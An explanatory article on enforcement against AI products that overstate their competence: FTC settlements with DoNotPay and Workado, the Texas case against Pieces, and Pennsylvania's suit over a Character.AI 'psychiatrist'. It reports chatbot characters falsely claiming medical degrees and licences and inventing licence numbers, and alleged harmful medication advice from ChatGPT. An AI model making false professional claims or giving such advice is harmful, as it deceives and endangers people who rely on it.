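DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC announced a complaint alleging that DoNotPay had presented the service as an adequate substitute for a human lawyer's expertise. According to the FTC, the company hadn't tested whether its "AI lawyer" wrote documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer would, and it hadn't hired lawyers to check the quality of the legal features.

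This main charge was about missing evidence, so the agency didn't have to show that a particular document was faulty or that a customer had lost a case because of it. In letters to people who had commented on the settlement, the FTC (2025) explained that two narrower charges concerned claims it considered false or misleading. DoNotPay had claimed that it could check a small business's website for violations of state and federal law using only the customer's email address. It had also advertised its general subscription as including features that it lacked.

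DoNotPay settled with the FTC, whose commissioners approved the final order 5 to 0 in January 2025. The order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limitations of the legal features. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. According to the FTC case summary, the same restriction covers claims about replacing "any professional service".

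Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to do more than ban unsupported claims. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted it to require clear disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice and an explanation of how the AI works. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before and after release, including audits of the company that developed the AI system. The FTC refused both requests because it thought the ban was enough.

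The order therefore regulates DoNotPay's advertising much more than its product. The company could drop the slogan without changing the software, or keep the slogan if it had "competent and reliable evidence" that met the accepted standards of the relevant field.

That evidence would now be easier to get for a narrow claim. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT and three legal products answered legal research questions more accurately than lawyers working without AI. A company whose product scored that well could perhaps advertise it as more accurate than lawyers at research. Such a score still couldn't justify calling the product a "robot lawyer" in the sense of a full substitute, because lawyers also draw out facts that clients didn't think to mention, negotiate and appear in court.

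Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided how subscribers understood the slogan. Some may have taken it literally and others as a joke about parking tickets. We can't tell from the case how many relied on a document because a "lawyer" had written it.

### Accuracy figures that didn't fit the product

Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, and that the model behind it had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. The company settled without paying money. The FTC ordered it to stop making unsubstantiated claims (Techdirt, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, 2026).

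Workado sold a specialist tool as a general one, the reverse of giving a general chatbot a professional title. The tool might have worked decently for a teacher checking essays, but for an editor checking web articles it would have been about as accurate as guessing. In both kinds of case, the company needs evidence that covers the use it advertises. For instance, a perfect score on medical exam questions would support a claim about exam questions but not one about real patients.

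Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. If it advertises such figures, it now has to explain what they mean and how it calculated them.

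A rate that low is hard to establish. Suppose reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors. The highest error rate r that is still consistent with this result at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 ÷ n

To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The figure also depends on what the company counts. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one in every 5,000 summaries. A company that decides which errors are "severe" can also lower the rate without improving the product.

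Under Texas's deceptive trade practices law, private consumers who sue over a false claim have to show that they relied on it to their detriment, but the attorney general can sue without showing reliance.

### Whether people expect accuracy from every AI

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader theory of what consumers expect. In a draft policy statement, it warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. As Keith Fentonmiller summarises the FTC's reasoning in Techdirt, AI companies market their products as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible, and steering a model towards some other goal without telling them is probably deceptive.

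Fentonmiller objects that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, which is a fair criticism of its theory of expectations. The experiments on always-wrong assistants showed that people often accept what chatbots tell them, but that doesn't mean they think accuracy was the developer's only aim. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort after a bereavement may want tact more than completeness. DoNotPay, by contrast, made a specific comparison with lawyers, and the agency could ask for evidence to support it.

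A company could avoid liability under the proposal by clearly disclosing its other goals. Fentonmiller doubts that this would work for Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic viewpoint but has the slogan "Truthly tells you the truth". An "AI doctor" with a notice saying it doesn't give medical advice has the same problem. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object more fundamentally that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

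The theory is more convincing for some specialist products than for general chatbots. Suppose the maker of an "AI nurse" secretly instructed it to recommend the maker's own clinics. Most users would expect a nurse to put the patient's interests first, and the hidden instruction could affect where they went for treatment. The ordinary deception test might well cover this without any new policy.

### Characters that claim to have a medical licence

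Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to them. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, in state court to stop what it called the unlawful practice of medicine. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* notes that the suit relies on the state's decades-old Medical Practice Act, not a new AI statute.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) gives the state's version of events. An investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit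 as a Doctor". It also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, for which it gave an invalid number.

The state alleges that Emilie had about 45,500 interactions with users by mid-April. That figure doesn't measure how many people were involved, or whether they believed her or followed her advice. The investigator's conversation isn't evidence of reliance either, since he knew he was testing a chatbot. But the state doesn't need such evidence, because under the Medical Practice Act a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone.

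Pennsylvania has been looking for misleading chatbots since February, when it set up a task force of 12 state employees and a complaints system. The system had received 18 complaints by May, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026). This small number is a poor guide to how many people chatbots have misled, because someone who believes a chatbot has no reason to complain.

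In its defence, Character.AI says that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. It also displays notices that users shouldn't rely on characters for professional advice, according to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026). The legal argument behind this, as the law firm Dechert describes it, is that users can't reasonably claim to have relied on a conversation if the company told them it was fictional.

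The argument has some force, because someone who picks a character on a role-playing site has more warning than someone who downloads an app called "AI Doctor". But Emilie allegedly gave a specific false answer when asked directly about her licence, and users easily forget a general notice that characters are fictional once the character insists that its qualifications are real. The argument would help the company more against a user seeking damages than against a state that doesn't have to prove injury.

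The state may find it harder to show that the company practised medicine at all. Its petition alleges that Character Technologies does so by "allowing" a character to present itself as a licensed doctor while talking to the public. A court could accept that argument or decide that a user-made character playing a doctor doesn't amount to the company practising medicine. Fictional doctors are common in novels and films, but they don't respond to the symptoms of readers or viewers.

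When Duane Morris wrote about the case in May, no court had ruled on the allegations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character Technologies went bankrupt in October. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, with an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory laws, so it wouldn't by itself end Pennsylvania's request for an injunction. The bankruptcy could change who owns the characters.

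Forty attorneys general have filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They are worried partly about private conversations in which users discussed their mental health, sometimes with characters that presented themselves as therapists and doctors. A user who confided in a "psychologist" might have expected a psychologist's confidentiality. Users who rely on a title can therefore disclose more, and experiments that count accepted answers don't measure this.

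### What reporters found on other sites

A reporter from the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's approach on other chatbot services. Bots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test.

The reporter had to do more on some sites than on others to get a licence number from a chatbot. "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie was a ready-made character with more than 1,300 followers that gave its licence number as 12345. A character on Replika first refused to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. People who write "you are a doctor" themselves can hardly be misled about where the qualification came from, although they might still believe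 the advice. Someone who finds Dr. Jenna through a search has less reason to doubt the qualification.

Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its model produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role", just as it would invent a case citation. This describes the mechanism well and fits Diep's experiment, in which models with a neurosurgeon persona invented surgical training. It is less convincing as a defence, because a false licence number that sounds plausible could mislead someone. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a doctor at Penn State, told the reporter that she wasn't convinced the disclaimers on such sites get through to users.

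The reporter's test shows that false licence claims weren't unique to Character.AI, but it doesn't show how often they occur. The article gives no count of attempts, and the reporter asked for credentials that many users would not think to request.

### Suits over ordinary ChatGPT

Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern medical advice from ChatGPT, a product with no specialist name. David Rosenthal, from Washington, alleges that he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*, he claims that it helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay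 care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

If the allegations are true, both men relied heavily on a general chatbot that had no job title. That is consistent with the experiments in which people readily switched to an unlabelled chatbot's answers. But two lawsuits can't show how common such reliance is, or whether a specialist name would have increased it.

These plaintiffs also have to prove more than a regulator does. To win damages, a plaintiff normally has to connect the product to the harm, for example by showing that he took a particular dose because ChatGPT recommended it. Rosenthal became ill after he started using ChatGPT, but the timing alone doesn't establish that its advice was the cause. Records of the conversations could provide better evidence about reliance than anything in the regulators' cases.

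| Case | What the complaint is about | Outcome so far | Proof that users relied |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and DoNotPay | "Robot lawyer" claim without testing | Settlement, $193,000 | Not needed |
| FTC and Workado | 98% accuracy claim | Settlement, no payment | Not needed |
| Texas and Pieces Technologies | Stated hallucination rate | Settlement, no payment, wrongdoing denied | Not needed |
| Pennsylvania and Character.AI | Character claiming a medical licence | Allegations; no liability found as of May 2026 | Not needed |
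| Rosenthal and OpenAI | Medical advice from ordinary ChatGPT | Allegations | Probably needed for damages |

None of the three settlements includes a court's finding that users were deceived. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so a settlement is weaker evidence about what happened than a judgment. The regulators' cases show which claims authorities consider likely to mislead, but they contain almost no data on how users behaved.

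### State laws on titles and therapy

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing restrictions on healthcare titles to AI. These restrictions reserve titles such as "doctor" and "Dr." for licensed people, and the relevant licensing boards can now enforce them against a company that uses a reserved title in an AI product's advertising or output. AB 489 also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

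The law covers what the product writes as well as its advertising, so even a company that gives its bot a modest name has to test whether the bot claims a licence during a conversation, as Emilie allegedly did.

The AI nurse experiment suggests that the ban on implying that a human professional is involved may matter more than the restriction on titles, because only the human nurse got higher ratings than ChatGPT. Title laws also serve other purposes, such as ensuring that "doctor" reliably indicates that someone has a licence.

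Other states have concentrated on therapy. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, though the rules differ considerably. Tennessee prohibits companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional or as able to act like one. Nevada similarly restricts claims that an AI can provide professional mental health care. Illinois goes further and prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and even licensed therapists may not let an AI hold therapeutic conversations with their clients.

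A company could comply with a rule about advertising by renaming its "AI therapist" a "wellness companion" without changing the model. If the label had little effect on reliance, users would follow the advice about as much as before. The Illinois rule is harder to avoid by renaming a product, but it also restricts good products. Therabot reduced symptoms in a randomised trial, yet offering it as therapy in Illinois would probably be illegal even if clinicians read every message. The ban may be a reasonable precaution for someone who can see a therapist next week, but it could do more harm than the product to someone who would otherwise get no help. Still, some commercial bots responded badly to suicidal and delusional users, which is a good argument for some restriction.

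States without an AI statute can use older laws, as Pennsylvania did. According to a law firm's analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), regulators generally accept AI as a tool for licensed professionals but scrutinise products that claim to replace them. By that standard, a "clinical assistant" for doctors faces less legal risk than an "AI doctor" for patients, even if both run on the same model. This distinction makes sense if doctors catch more errors than patients do. However, doctors will still miss many of the model's omissions, and professional training did not stop the lawyers who filed false citations.

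A bill that the New York state senate passed in May 2026 would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a non-human system. Operators could face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill was awaiting action in the state assembly when Dechert described it. If it became law, the notice that Character.AI puts in every chat might still help some users, but reminding them that they were talking to a machine would no longer protect the company.
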